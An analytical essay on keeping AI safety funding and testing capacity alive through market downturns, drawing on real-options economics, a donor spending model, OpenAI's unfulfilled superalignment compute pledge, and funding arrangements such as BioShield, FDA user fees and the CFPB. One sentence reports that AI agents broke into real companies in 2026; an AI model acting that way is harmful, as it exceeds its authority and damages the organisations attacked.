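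Leicht's *Bubble Politics* focuses on this gap between markets and technology. Investors have bet on incompatible futures. For example, some expect a few countries to run AI for the whole world, while others expect every country to build its own data centres. They cannot both be right, so some investments will fail even if AI transforms the economy. Leicht expects the leading developers to keep making progress after a crash, but fears that policymakers will treat the crash as proof that the experts exaggerated. Those experts gained influence by predicting faster progress than most people expected, which makes them especially vulnerable to an apparent failure.

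A pause in AI progress could make the next advance more dangerous. Leicht (2024) points out in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that computing power would continue to get cheaper during the pause and more businesses would come to rely on AI. A new method could then spread very quickly, just after governments had relaxed. Leicht recommends building up expert staff and monitoring tools that are useful whether progress is fast or slow, and avoiding confident predictions that a quiet year would discredit.

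### Would a crash make regulation easier?

In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) expects that a crash would create demand for new laws. Congress wanted to act quickly after the 2008 financial crisis, and Ramzanali warns that reforms that take time to draft get shelved in such a rush. He therefore proposes preparing reforms now, including a new agency to regulate AI and digital markets, a legal separation between companies that develop AI and those that own data centres, and public funding for research that companies might abandon. The government could also turn bankrupt companies' data centres into a public computing service.

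Some campaigners add that after a crash, AI companies would have less money for lobbying and fewer political allies. Leicht agrees that anger at the industry would grow, but expects this to make crude crackdowns more likely than careful rules. Leicht grants that a small crash could be useful if it separated the debate about dangerous models from the commercial success of consumer products.

Both sides could be right, because they mostly describe different things. A crash could cut donations to safety research while making politicians keener to punish AI companies. The resulting laws might deal with debt, layoffs and monopolies, because voters would have just felt those harms, and do nothing for model testing. Safety advocates would have a better chance if they had a bill ready, but they would need to have paid for drafting it before the crash.

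The two outcomes also happen at different speeds. A donor can stop approving grants within days, as happened in November 2022, but Congress took almost two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 to pass its main financial reform. A research group therefore can't rely on a future regulator to pay next year's salaries.

### The share falls of autumn 2026

The recent fall in technology shares was a mild test of this exposure. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November 2026, to about 12 percent below its October record. Chip makers' shares fell further, losing a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

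There is no public sign so far that these falls have reduced any safety budget, but this is only weak reassurance. A 12 percent fall is far smaller than the halving of Open Philanthropy's assets in 2022, and some donors may still be richer than they were a year ago. Funders also tend to honour grants they have already promised, so any effect would appear first in new awards and renewals for 2027. The August estimates predate the falls, so anyone using them should check with the funders again.

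Political concern also didn't fade when share prices fell. The British institute's letter to the Prime Minister, and his call for humans to keep control of AI, both came more than three weeks after the worst day in the markets. This is some evidence that urgency doesn't have to fall when money does. Much of the alarm in 2026 came from AI agents breaking into real companies, and lower share prices give people no reason to doubt that those break-ins happened.

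### Safety research inside AI companies

Companies pay for a large amount of safety research themselves, but outsiders can rarely see how much. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put AI companies' spending at about $30 million a year, compared with an estimated $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024. Such estimates are usually based on the number of safety staff and their likely pay, so they can miss much of the computing cost. They are also far out of date for 2026.

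This money is more directly exposed to a crash than donations are. Ramzanali expects technology companies in a downturn to pause spending on activities that bring in no revenue, including research. Safety research that also makes a product more reliable would probably survive, but work on dangers that customers haven't yet encountered would be easier to cut.

The best-known company pledge failed during a boom. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported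 that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests.

The wording would have weakened the pledge even if OpenAI had kept it. OpenAI pledged a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount, while its total was growing quickly. If a company's computing power doubles every year, an amount equal to 20 percent of it today will be 10 percent after one year and 2.5 percent after three. The pledge also included no public timetable for handing over the computing power and no named outsider to check it.

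A fixed share is not always the right goal. Some safety questions need little computing power, and a team could waste a large allowance on poor experiments. OpenAI may also have had good reasons to spread safety work across the company, so that the people building a model were responsible for its behaviour. But it had made a specific promise, and outsiders had no regular figures showing whether the reorganisation increased or reduced the work.

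Some newer commitments involve time rather than money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models reliably do what people intend). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Outsiders can at least partly check a delay, because pausing training for six weeks should also delay the model's release. But neither promise guarantees safety researchers any money or computing power, and the company can end both by itself.

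To judge whether a company's safety research would survive a bad year, an auditor should ask how many full-time safety researchers it has, how many computing hours they requested and received each quarter, and who can refuse a request. Comparing the hours requested with the hours received would have revealed the shortfall at OpenAI months before its safety team's leaders resigned.

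## Deciding what to commit to and what to keep open

An arrangement that keeps a safety programme going through a bad year will also keep it going after it is found not to work. Anyone designing a testing institute or a research fund therefore has to choose which parts to fix now and which to leave open until they know more. Economists have studied this choice for factories, mines and power stations in what they call real-options theory. A real option is the right to build something later, much as a financial option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. It can be valuable even if its owner never uses it. The standard textbook is by Dixit and Pindyck (1994).

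### Why waiting has a value

The theory applies when a decision is hard to undo, its payoff is uncertain and the decision-maker can wait. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, imagine a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can postpone the canal and still build it next year, but it cannot restore the park after building. So it should not build if the expected benefits only just exceed the costs, because by waiting it might learn that the benefits are smaller than it thought.

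To work out how large the margin should be, McDonald and Siegel let the value of the finished project drift randomly over time. With *r* as the interest rate, *σ* as the yearly volatility of the project's value and *α* as its expected growth, an investor who is neutral about risk should wait until

benefits / costs = ε / (ε − 1), where ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = r

If interest is 2 percent, volatility is about 14 percent and expected growth is zero, then ε is 2 and the benefits must reach twice the costs. A project whose benefits equal its costs is then worth 25 cents per dollar of building cost, while an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would value it at zero. McDonald and Siegel's 1986 version also gives a threshold of twice the costs for reasonable inputs.

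The required margin shrinks quickly when waiting lowers the project's expected value. If that value is expected to fall by 5 percent a year, the same formula gives a threshold of 1.19 times the costs. If there is instead a 5 percent chance each year that the opportunity disappears, the threshold is about 1.46 times the costs. Safety work often faces this kind of loss, since a capacity to prevent a disaster is worth little if the disaster comes first.

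The general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) is to invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of what one would learn by waiting.

### Building now, waiting, or keeping a core

Suppose a government is considering a testing capacity that costs £100 million. There is a 40 percent chance that the risk proves high, in which case the capacity prevents £300 million of harm. Otherwise it prevents nothing. In a few years the government will know whether the risk is high.

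| Plan | Result if the risk is high (£m) | Result if the risk is low (£m) | Average (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 200 | −100 | 20 |
| Wait, with no lead time | 200 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait, and late capacity keeps half its value | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Build a core now, finish it if needed | 190 | −30 | 58 |

With no lead time, waiting is clearly best. It saves £100 million in the 60 percent of cases where the risk is low. The average saving is therefore £60 million, which is the whole difference between the first two rows.

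Real capacity takes time to build, so a government that waits will have it late. If late capacity keeps only a fraction *f* of its value, waiting has an expected value of 0.4 × (300*f* − 100), in millions of pounds. Building now is better when *f* is below 0.5. Bernanke's rule gives the same answer, because below that point the expected harm that late capacity fails to prevent, 0.4 × 300 × (1 − *f*), exceeds the expected £60 million that waiting saves.

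In the last row, the government splits the project, spending £30 million now on a core and, if the risk proves high, another £80 million to complete the project on time. This costs £10 million more than building everything at once if the government needs the full capacity, but saves £70 million if it doesn't. Building the core first is better than waiting whenever *f* is below about 0.82, and better than building everything now unless the chance of a high risk is above 87.5 percent.

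The evidence will rarely be this clear. Suppose the government learns about the risk from tests that give the right answer only 80 percent of the time, whether the risk is high or low. It will sometimes build unnecessarily and sometimes fail to build when it should. The value of waiting with no lead time falls from £80 million to £52 million, and that of the core from £58 million to £31 million. Building now is still worth £20 million because it doesn't depend on the tests. Poor evidence therefore weakens the case for flexibility, even though people often give uncertainty as the reason to stay flexible.

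### When a cut is the right decision

In this example, the core is the best plan if lead times are long, even though it ends in a cut six times out of ten. In those cases, the government spends £30 million in a period of concern, learns that the risk is low and closes the programme. An outsider who saw only the budget would probably call this a stop-go cycle, but the government would have made no mistake. The £30 million already spent would not be a reason to keep the core open, since no later decision can recover it.

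In McDonald and Siegel's model, more uncertainty raises both the value of being able to wait and the margin by which a project's benefits must exceed its cost to justify investing now. This is particularly relevant to AI, where testing methods go out of date quickly and nobody knows which dangers will matter most in five years. A guaranteed budget may also tie up specialists whom a better project needs.

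Some pauses can be rational even while the underlying question is still open. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models investors who compete to make the same discovery and see the results of each attempt only after a delay. Their investment falls for a while, stops completely, then starts again. If the delay is short enough, the pauses disappear. Safety funders compete less than these investors do, so the model is not a close match, but it shows that an irregular budget doesn't prove that funders have forgotten the risk.

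Flexibility is valuable only if someone later uses it well. Suppose that if the risk proves high, the government pays to finish the core with probability *q*. The core is then worth £(88*q* − 30) million, and building everything now is better if *q* is below about 57 percent. Ministers may sincerely promise to finish a programme in an emergency and then prefer to spend the money on something else, a problem economists call time inconsistency. A finished institute can also lose its budget, so this is a reason to build early only where cutting finished capacity is harder than breaking a promise.

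### What lead times change

Economists disagree about whether a long construction time makes it better to start early. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, found that it can be a reason to wait. Their main example is a factory that takes at least six years to build, costs at most $1 million a year, and earns nothing until it is complete. Construction costs $5.65 million in today's money, but the owner should start only if a finished factory would be worth at least $11.02 million today.

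Part of this gap is the income the owner misses during construction. Allowing for that income reduces the $11.02 million to $7.69 million, which is still well above the cost. The rest of the gap is the value of being able to wait, as in the canal example.

The threshold falls as the work proceeds because the owner has less left to spend and less time to wait. With $3 million to go, the owner should continue if a finished factory would be worth at least $5.21 million, less than half the value needed to begin. Money already spent does not affect this decision. A government could therefore be right to finish an institute that it would not start today.

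Majd and Pindyck assume that the owner can stop and restart work at no cost. They mention that one could add the cost of maintaining a partly built factory, but they leave it out. Their assumption may be roughly true of an unfinished wall, but it is a poor description of a team whose experienced members leave when the money stops.

Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) reached a different result by considering what a firm misses while it builds. If prices jump, a firm that has already started can soon sell at the higher price, while one that waited still has years of construction ahead. The firm that started early can also close the project on completion if prices collapse. Starting early protects a firm against missing the good years, so greater uncertainty can be a reason to start sooner.

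Their reasoning is right, but their numbers are wrong because they confused the yearly volatility of the price with its spread over the whole construction period. Sødal (2001) found this error in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*. The table gives some of Sødal's corrected results for a firm with running costs of 1 a year and an entry cost of 1.

| Yearly volatility | Enter at, no lag | Leave at, no lag | Enter at, six-year lag | Leave at, six-year lag |
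|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.025 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 1.243 | 0.834 | 1.146 | 0.793 |
| 20% | 1.405 | 0.751 | 1.145 | 0.666 |
| 45% | 1.791 | 0.623 | 1.072 | 0.450 |

Without a lag, a firm facing 20 percent volatility should wait until the price is 37 percent above the level at which it would enter under certainty. With a six-year lag, the figure is only 12 percent, so the lag removes most of the reason to wait. Bar-Ilan and Strange had reported that moderate uncertainty could push the entry price below the certainty level. Sødal found that this would take a lag of more than 12 years, which is unlikely for a project that costs only as much as one year of running it.

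An electricity company is a closer parallel to a safety agency, because it has to meet demand whenever it appears. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, compared power plants that take one year to build with plants that take eight. With the one-year plants, greater uncertainty about demand led the company to build later and larger. With the eight-year plants, greater uncertainty made little difference, and for plausible inputs it led the company to build slightly earlier and smaller. The company's next decision also depended on its total capacity, including plants still under construction. A government deciding whether to expand its testing should likewise count staff it has hired but not yet trained as part of its capacity.

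Other work suggests that the answer depends on the project. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) finds that uncertainty discourages investment when lags are short but can encourage it over some range when they are long. *Implementation lag and the investment decision* (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013) finds that longer lags usually raise the threshold for investing, but can lower it if the investor can undo enough of the project or if the project's value is growing fast enough.

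These papers differ mainly in what a late start costs. For a factory with steady earnings, it costs a few years of income. For a safety capacity, it may cost most of the benefit, because the harm may come while the government is still hiring. A planner can make a rough estimate of *f* by assuming that the harm would be spread evenly over the period of danger:

*f* = 1 − (lead time − warning time) / length of the danger

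With a four-year lead time, one year of warning and a danger that lasts six years, *f* is 0.5, which makes building now and waiting equally good in the example. If the danger lasts 20 years, *f* is 0.85, and waiting is better than building even the core now. For a single catastrophe, *f* is instead the chance that the capacity is ready before it happens, which could be close to zero.

### Why keep a capacity that runs at a loss

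Restart costs create a gap between the conditions that justify opening a programme and those that justify closing it. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, calculated separate prices at which a firm should enter a market and leave it. At prices between the two, the firm's best choice depends on whether it is already in the market, an effect economists call hysteresis. Dixit found that the gap is significant even when the cost of entry is small.

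In Sødal's table, at 20 percent volatility and with no lag, the firm enters when the price reaches 1.405 and leaves only when it falls to 0.751, so it tolerates a loss of about a quarter of its running costs before it quits. With a six-year lag, it stays until the loss is a third, because returning later would take six years. Real firms also often absorb losses for long periods without closing, a pattern Dixit (1992) tries to explain in *Investment and Hysteresis*.

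The testing core example has a gap of this kind. Suppose late capacity keeps half its value and the core, once built, costs £5 million to maintain until the government knows whether the risk is high. A government without a core should build one if the chance of a high risk is above about 21 percent. A government that already has one should keep it as long as the chance is above 3 percent. So if the estimate falls from 40 percent to 10 percent, the government should keep its core but not start a second one.

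This justifies keeping a core only for a limited time. If there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, having the core is worth £17 million more than starting late. If upkeep is £5 million a year and the question will take more than about three years to settle, the government should close the core.

When freight rates are low, a shipowner who doesn't want to sail or scrap a ship can lay it up at a small yearly cost and bring it back later. Sødal describes a model with four separate thresholds, for building, returning to service, laying up and scrapping. Laying up makes sense only if it costs much less than sailing and switching is not too expensive. This approach suits a computer cluster or a set of testing tools fairly well, but not specialists, who can't sit idle for four years and keep their skills. A core team therefore needs real work even in quiet times.

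Restart costs are a weaker reason to commit to a particular line of research. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, studied research projects with unpredictable outcomes and found that a firm may do best to abandon a project quickly as its prospects worsen, sometimes while the project's expected profit is still positive. A research programme may need to keep its people while dropping their project.

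### How fast should donors spend?

Donors face a similar choice with their savings. Spending now starts research sooner, but saving earns a return and lets them act on better information later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people.

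The model treats all donors to AI safety as a single donor. Each year this donor divides its money between research, influence over AI developers and saving. Spending on research and influence builds up a stock of each, which decays over time, and the two stocks together determine how well prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra work does little at first, then a lot, then little again. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI.

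With Cook's best guesses for the inputs, the stock of research changes like this:

yearly change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's spending raises that year's output by only 23 percent. A donor who spends double one year and nothing the next therefore gets about 38 percent less new research than one who spends the same total evenly, a consequence of stop-go funding that Cook and Corlouer do not discuss. The exponent is a guess, however, and Popp did not find such steeply diminishing returns in energy research. In the model, influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, much faster than research does, so a long break would harm a donor's relationships with AI companies more than its accumulated research.

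The best yearly spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the donor's capital, were roughly as follows.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected by 2030 | AGI expected by 2040 | AGI expected by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

The dates are medians, so AGI is as likely to come before them as after. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were spending at most 3 percent a year and concluded that this was too little. The bottom row has the widest range because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and there is plenty of time, the donor should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but saving is pointless if there is little time.

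The gains from choosing the best spending rate are smaller than the range of rates suggests. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent, the best plan raised the chance of success by 1.6 to 39 percent in relative terms, depending on the case. In November 2022, Cook added a simulation that allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, and the best constant rate was only 4 to 6 percent. If donors could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend at about 8 percent before then and 6 percent after. These figures are probably more useful to a donor than the 35 percent rate, which requires confidence in both an early date and a hard problem, but the simulation used few samples.

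### Errors in the model, and inputs that have changed

Commenters found serious problems soon after publication. One wrote several pages of comments after a quick skim and thought the mistakes were large enough to make the numerical results unreliable. The clearest error concerns money kept for a "fire alarm", a short period in which everyone knows AGI is close. The model gives spending in that period a different exponent, so its value compared with earlier spending depends on the unit of money. With Cook's exponents for research, $100 million does about three times as much before the alarm as after it if the user enters the sum in millions of dollars, but 100 times as much if the user enters it in dollars.

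Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after the alarm, so this error does not affect them. The later simulation allowed such spending but assumed the same returns before and after the alarm, so it also avoids the error. The write-up is also inconsistent about the gain over a constant 4 percent for medium difficulty and a 2040 date, which is 14.9 percent in the table and about 30 percent in the discussion.

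Other objections concern what the model leaves out. It assumes a single donor, but several donors who react to one another may behave very differently. It also assumes that extra money always does at least some good, but very rapid spending could damage the field's reputation, and good projects might run out. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its poor treatment of research funded by others. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted to having thought about some of them for only five minutes.

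Several of the model's inputs have changed since 2022. Its starting capital of $4 billion was a share of an estimated $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy 18 days after the model appeared. Removing his fortune cuts the starting capital by about half, and in the model, a poorer donor should spend a smaller share of its capital. But other donors have since become richer. Nine funders were expected to give $1.78 billion in 2026, almost half of the model's starting capital.

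We cannot tell from that sum whether donors now spend fast enough, because nobody has published how much capital they have set aside for AI safety. They are spending 35 percent of it a year if they have set aside $5.1 billion, but 5 percent if they have set aside $36 billion.

The expected date of AGI has probably moved closer, which favours faster spending. Cook and Corlouer's middle case used a median of 2040, in line with a public forecast from October 2022. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that many experts expected companies to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and they chose examples that support that position. But Cook and Corlouer's shortest case put the median eight years ahead,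 which would now be 2034, and people who aren't alarmists could find that plausible too.

Other changes favour slower spending or have unclear effects. The model assumes that donors' money grows by 20 percent a year at first and by 8.5 percent later. But growth can be negative, as it was when shares fell in autumn 2026, and slower growth lowers the best spending rate. Governments had no AI testing institutes in 2022 and now have several, so donors pay for a smaller part of the total work than the model assumes. AI tools can also make research cheaper, which would be a reason to save some money for later.

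The model is therefore better for exploring how a donor's beliefs should affect spending than for choosing a percentage. A donor could run it with two or three sets of current inputs, leave out the fire alarm, and see whether the present spending rate is too low under every set.

### A rule for sorting activities

Asking the same few questions about each part of a safety programme can help determine whether to commit to it now, commit only to a core of it, or decide later.

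1. If work started only after the evidence arrived, how much of its value would remain? If the answer is nearly all of it, decide later.
2. If waiting would lose a lot, could a smaller and cheaper version be expanded in time? If so, keep a core.
3. If no smaller version would work, or if nobody can be trusted to pay for the expansion, compare the full cost with the expected benefit. Commit if the benefit is clearly larger, and otherwise leave the activity out.

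In the worked example, "nearly all" meant more than about 82 percent. This threshold depends on the costs and the chance that the risk is high, so each programme should calculate its own. Programmes should also apply the questions to each activity rather than to a whole institute, because the answers differ between activities.

| Activity | What a late start loses | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | Years of recruitment and experience | Keep a core |
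| Computing contracts | Little, unless computing is scarce | Decide later, but reserve some capacity |
| Research grants | Trained people more than particular topics | Commit to people, decide on projects in stages |
| Legal powers | Years of legislation | Commit to the powers, decide later when to use them |

**Testing staff.** The core must be large enough to grow in time. If a team can grow by a share *g* each year without the quality of its work suffering, then

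core = staff needed in an emergency / (1 + *g*)^(years of warning)

An institute that would need 100 specialists and can grow by 50 percent a year needs a permanent staff of 44 if it expects two years of warning, or 67 if it expects one. AI's cyber abilities have recently been doubling in less than five months, so one year is the safer assumption. The remaining posts can be temporary, as long as the institute says so when it hires.

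An institute can usually rent more computing power within months, except during a general alarm, when companies and governments all want the same machines. A long contract may tie it to old chips. Suppose a year's computing normally costs £10 million but would cost £25 million in a rush. Paying £1 million for the option to buy it at the normal price would save £15 million in a rush, so the option is worthwhile if the chance of needing the computing in a rush is above one in 15.

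**Research grants.** Early research can be worth funding for the information it provides, an argument that Majd and Pindyck credit to Roberts and Weitzman (1981). Suppose a pilot study costs £1 million, the full project costs another £10 million, and there is a 30 percent chance that the idea works and is worth £30 million. Paying for everything at once loses £2 million on average. Paying for the pilot and continuing only if it shows that the idea works gains £5 million on average. Funders should therefore approve projects in stages and be willing to stop them, as Weeds's result suggests.

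Salaries need different treatment, since even a short gap between grants drives some people out of laboratories that have only one grant. A funder can, for example, guarantee a researcher's pay for three years but leave the third year's project open. This costs more than ending the pay with the project. It makes sense for people with scarce skills that would transfer to another safety question, but less sense for work that any competent engineer could take up.

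There is a good case for creating a legal power before anyone is sure it will be needed, because a law can take years to pass and an unused power takes little effort to maintain. Detailed testing requirements are better left until later, since they go out of date quickly and a regulator can write them under its existing powers.

Barnett and Scher make the most ambitious proposal of this kind. They want governments to build an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development) and to decide separately whether to use it. They argue that even people who doubt the danger should want humanity to be able to stop.

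Giving a government the ability to halt AI development is somewhat more controversial than Barnett and Scher suggest. A government that has this ability is more likely to order a halt than one that doesn't, and Barnett and Scher openly favour a halt. They also rate the risk of locking in bad political arrangements as medium in their preferred scenario. Someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake should count the chance of misuse as a drawback of the power. A narrower power, such as the right to test a model before its release, would carry less of that risk and could be in force sooner.

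## Choosing arrangements that protect the money

Once a government or donor has decided which parts of a safety programme to keep going, it has to fund them through years when few people are worried. Several arrangements can help, but each stops only some people from cutting the money, so a planner should first ask who is likely to try. Britain's four-year plan for its AI Security Institute means the institute doesn't have to argue for its budget every year, but ministers wrote the plan and can change it.

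### Advance appropriations

An advance appropriation continues unless legislators vote to take it back, whereas an ordinary yearly budget ends if they do nothing. Only a legislature can grant an advance appropriation, and a later legislature can always undo it.

Project BioShield shows how long such a promise can last. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the US government wanted drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but companies saw little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on products they might never sell. So in its fiscal 2004 budget, Congress set aside $5.593 billion to buy such products over ten years, and the health department could sign a purchase contract years before a product was ready. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's analysis, *The Project BioShield Act*.

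| Use of the ten-year reserve | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drugs and vaccines | About $3,300 million | 59% |
| Developing them at an earlier stage | $1,825 million | 33% |
| Basic research | $304 million | 5% |
| Preparing for pandemic flu | $137 million | 2% |
| Cancelled | $25 million | Under 1% |

For five years Congress left the reserve almost untouched. From 2009 it took money out every year, and by 2013 it had removed 41 percent of the total. Four-fifths of what it removed went to developing the kinds of products the reserve was meant to buy. That may have been a sensible correction, since a vaccine has to be developed before the government can buy it.

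The contracts also limited how much the government paid when a company failed to deliver. In 2004 the health department promised VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a milestone, the department ended the contract in 2006, and the company kept only about $2 million. But the country had lost two years and had to rely on the older vaccine.

When the reserve expired in 2013, Congress switched to yearly funding. Companies objected, saying the multi-year reserve had helped them persuade managers and investors to back a product. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Defense Department and NASA manage complex, multi-year purchases with yearly appropriations. It also noted that Congress might stop paying altogether, because no such attack had occurred since 2001 and the risk might no longer seem to justify the cost.

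Congress kept paying, granting $670 million for 2014 ($255 million for purchases and $415 million for development). The reserve had supplied an average of about $513 million a year for the same two purposes. By 2026 the budget for purchases alone had reached $850 million, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), a budget request from the health department's preparedness office. Inflation explains only part of that growth.

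Yearly funding gives opponents a chance to cut every year. The administration has asked for $725 million for 2027, a 15 percent cut. It proposed the same cut for 2026, but Congress raised the budget instead. BioShield has kept its support under both systems, which suggests that legislators' backing mattered more than the form of the appropriation.

A plan without money is much weaker than either system. US law requires a regular five-year budget for medical products of this kind. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) covers 2025 to 2029 but appeared in July 2026, when the first year was over and the second was nearly over. Its covering letter says that it reflects assessed need and does not replace the president's request. The plan calls for $33.2 billion over three years for the agency that runs BioShield, but the agency would receive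 only $5.3 billion at 2026 funding levels (CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*).

For an AI testing institute, an advance appropriation covering one or two years is probably better than one covering ten. A ten-year appropriation builds up a large unspent balance that later legislators will be tempted to take back, and nobody knows what testing will cost in 2036. Congress already funds most medical care for veterans a year ahead so that hospitals can stay open when the budget is late. An institute that already had next year's money would have a year to contest a cut or to shrink without losing the staff it most needs.

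### Fees on the regulated industry

A legislature can also make companies pay for their own regulation. Cutting the regulator's budget then saves taxpayers little, which removes one of the usual reasons for doing so.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. The fee for a new application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) reports that fees supplied over 70 percent of the agency's budget for human drugs in 2025. The agency can carry unspent fees forward. American Action Forum's *Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* says this lets it plan a burst of hiring without a sudden drop in funding.

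The law also contains a trigger to stop Congress from using the fees as an excuse to withdraw public funding. The FDA may collect the fees only if that funding stays above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. A large cut would therefore also cost the agency its fee income, which gives legislators a strong reason to avoid one.

Even so, the fees offer less protection than they seem to. Congress still decides each year how much fee money the agency may collect, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* explains. The trigger also protects spending but not jobs. ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) reports that the government eliminated 3,500 FDA posts, nearly a fifth of the workforce, despite the fees. Protecting drug review can also lead to cuts in the agency's other work. The Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could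 Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* cites agency staff who said that, under one proposed budget, the FDA might have to make such cuts to keep its spending on drug review above the required minimum.

Drug reviews have become much faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) reports that the median review took 26.6 months before the 1992 law and 9.9 months after another reform in 2012. This is a before-and-after comparison, and Congress created several faster routes to approval over the same period, so fees can't explain the whole drop, but they probably contributed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, cites one researcher's finding that fees shortened reviews and another's that the extra staff they paid for improved performance.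 Tax money might have paid for the same staff if Congress had been willing to provide it.

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry instead of the public. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the terms privately with drug companies. It also holds meetings for patients and the public, but Ziaks and colleagues found that 45 of the 54 people who attended the latest published series had ties to the industry. David Graham, an FDA drug safety officer for almost 20 years, described the agency as existing to approve drugs and "make industry happy" (*What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?*). This is good evidence that companies have access to the regulator, but it doesn't show that fees led the FDA to approve worse drugs. A regulator that depends on legislators can also come under industry pressure through them.

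The timing of renewals gives companies extra leverage. The current law expires in September 2027, and the health secretary must send Congress the next agreements by 15 January 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. If companies and the agency fail to agree, the agency could lose most of the money that pays its reviewers.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has recovered most of its budget from industry fees since the early 1990s. Congress still votes on the budget each year, and the fees repay the Treasury. Each reactor owner pays an annual charge, and applicants pay for staff time, recently at around $300 an hour. Hourly billing gives the regulator no financial reason to finish quickly, and reviews of new reactor designs have often taken years. The drug agreements, by contrast, set deadlines.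 When reactors close, the owners of the remaining reactors pay a larger share of the bill. After complaints about this, Congress capped the annual charge in 2018.

AI regulators would have even fewer payers. If five developers shared a £60 million bill equally and one left the market, the other four would have to pay £15 million each instead of £12 million, or the regulator would lose a fifth of its income. Each developer would also know how much harm it could do by leaving. A legislature could reduce these problems by fixing the fee formula in law, charging developers whether or not they pass their tests, and letting the regulator save a year's income. The legislature should not let the companies negotiate the terms every five years.

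### Funding outside the yearly budget

Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices loans, credit cards and similar products, from yearly budget politics. The 2010 law that created the bureau lets its director request money each quarter from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The limit was 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating costs, adjusted for rising pay. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025) records that the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024 by seven votes to two.

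Opponents reasonably objected that a yearly budget gives elected politicians a regular chance to correct an agency, and that an agency with guaranteed income can keep making bad rules. Supporters replied that a body that polices powerful companies needs some distance from politicians who take those companies' donations.

In July 2025, Congress used a type of budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate to cut the limit to 6.5 percent. This lowered that year's maximum from $823 million to $446 million. The Senate's adviser on procedure had ruled out a harsher version, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Budget bill includes huge cuts to CFPB budget* (2025). Mogilnicki and Bartholomew (2025), in *What's Next For CFPB After 'Big Beautiful' Funding Cuts*, expected the new limit to change little in the short run, because the administration already planned to shrink the bureau.

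The more serious weakness was that the 2010 law protected the money from a hostile Congress but not from a hostile director, because the money arrived only if the director asked for it. An acting director had skipped one quarterly request in 2018. In 2025 a new acting director, Russell Vought, stopped asking and ran down the bureau's savings. The Justice Department then argued that the bureau could not legally request money at all, because the law refers to the central bank's "combined earnings" and the bank had been running at a loss since 2022. In July 2026 Vought told a House committee that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" (Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*).

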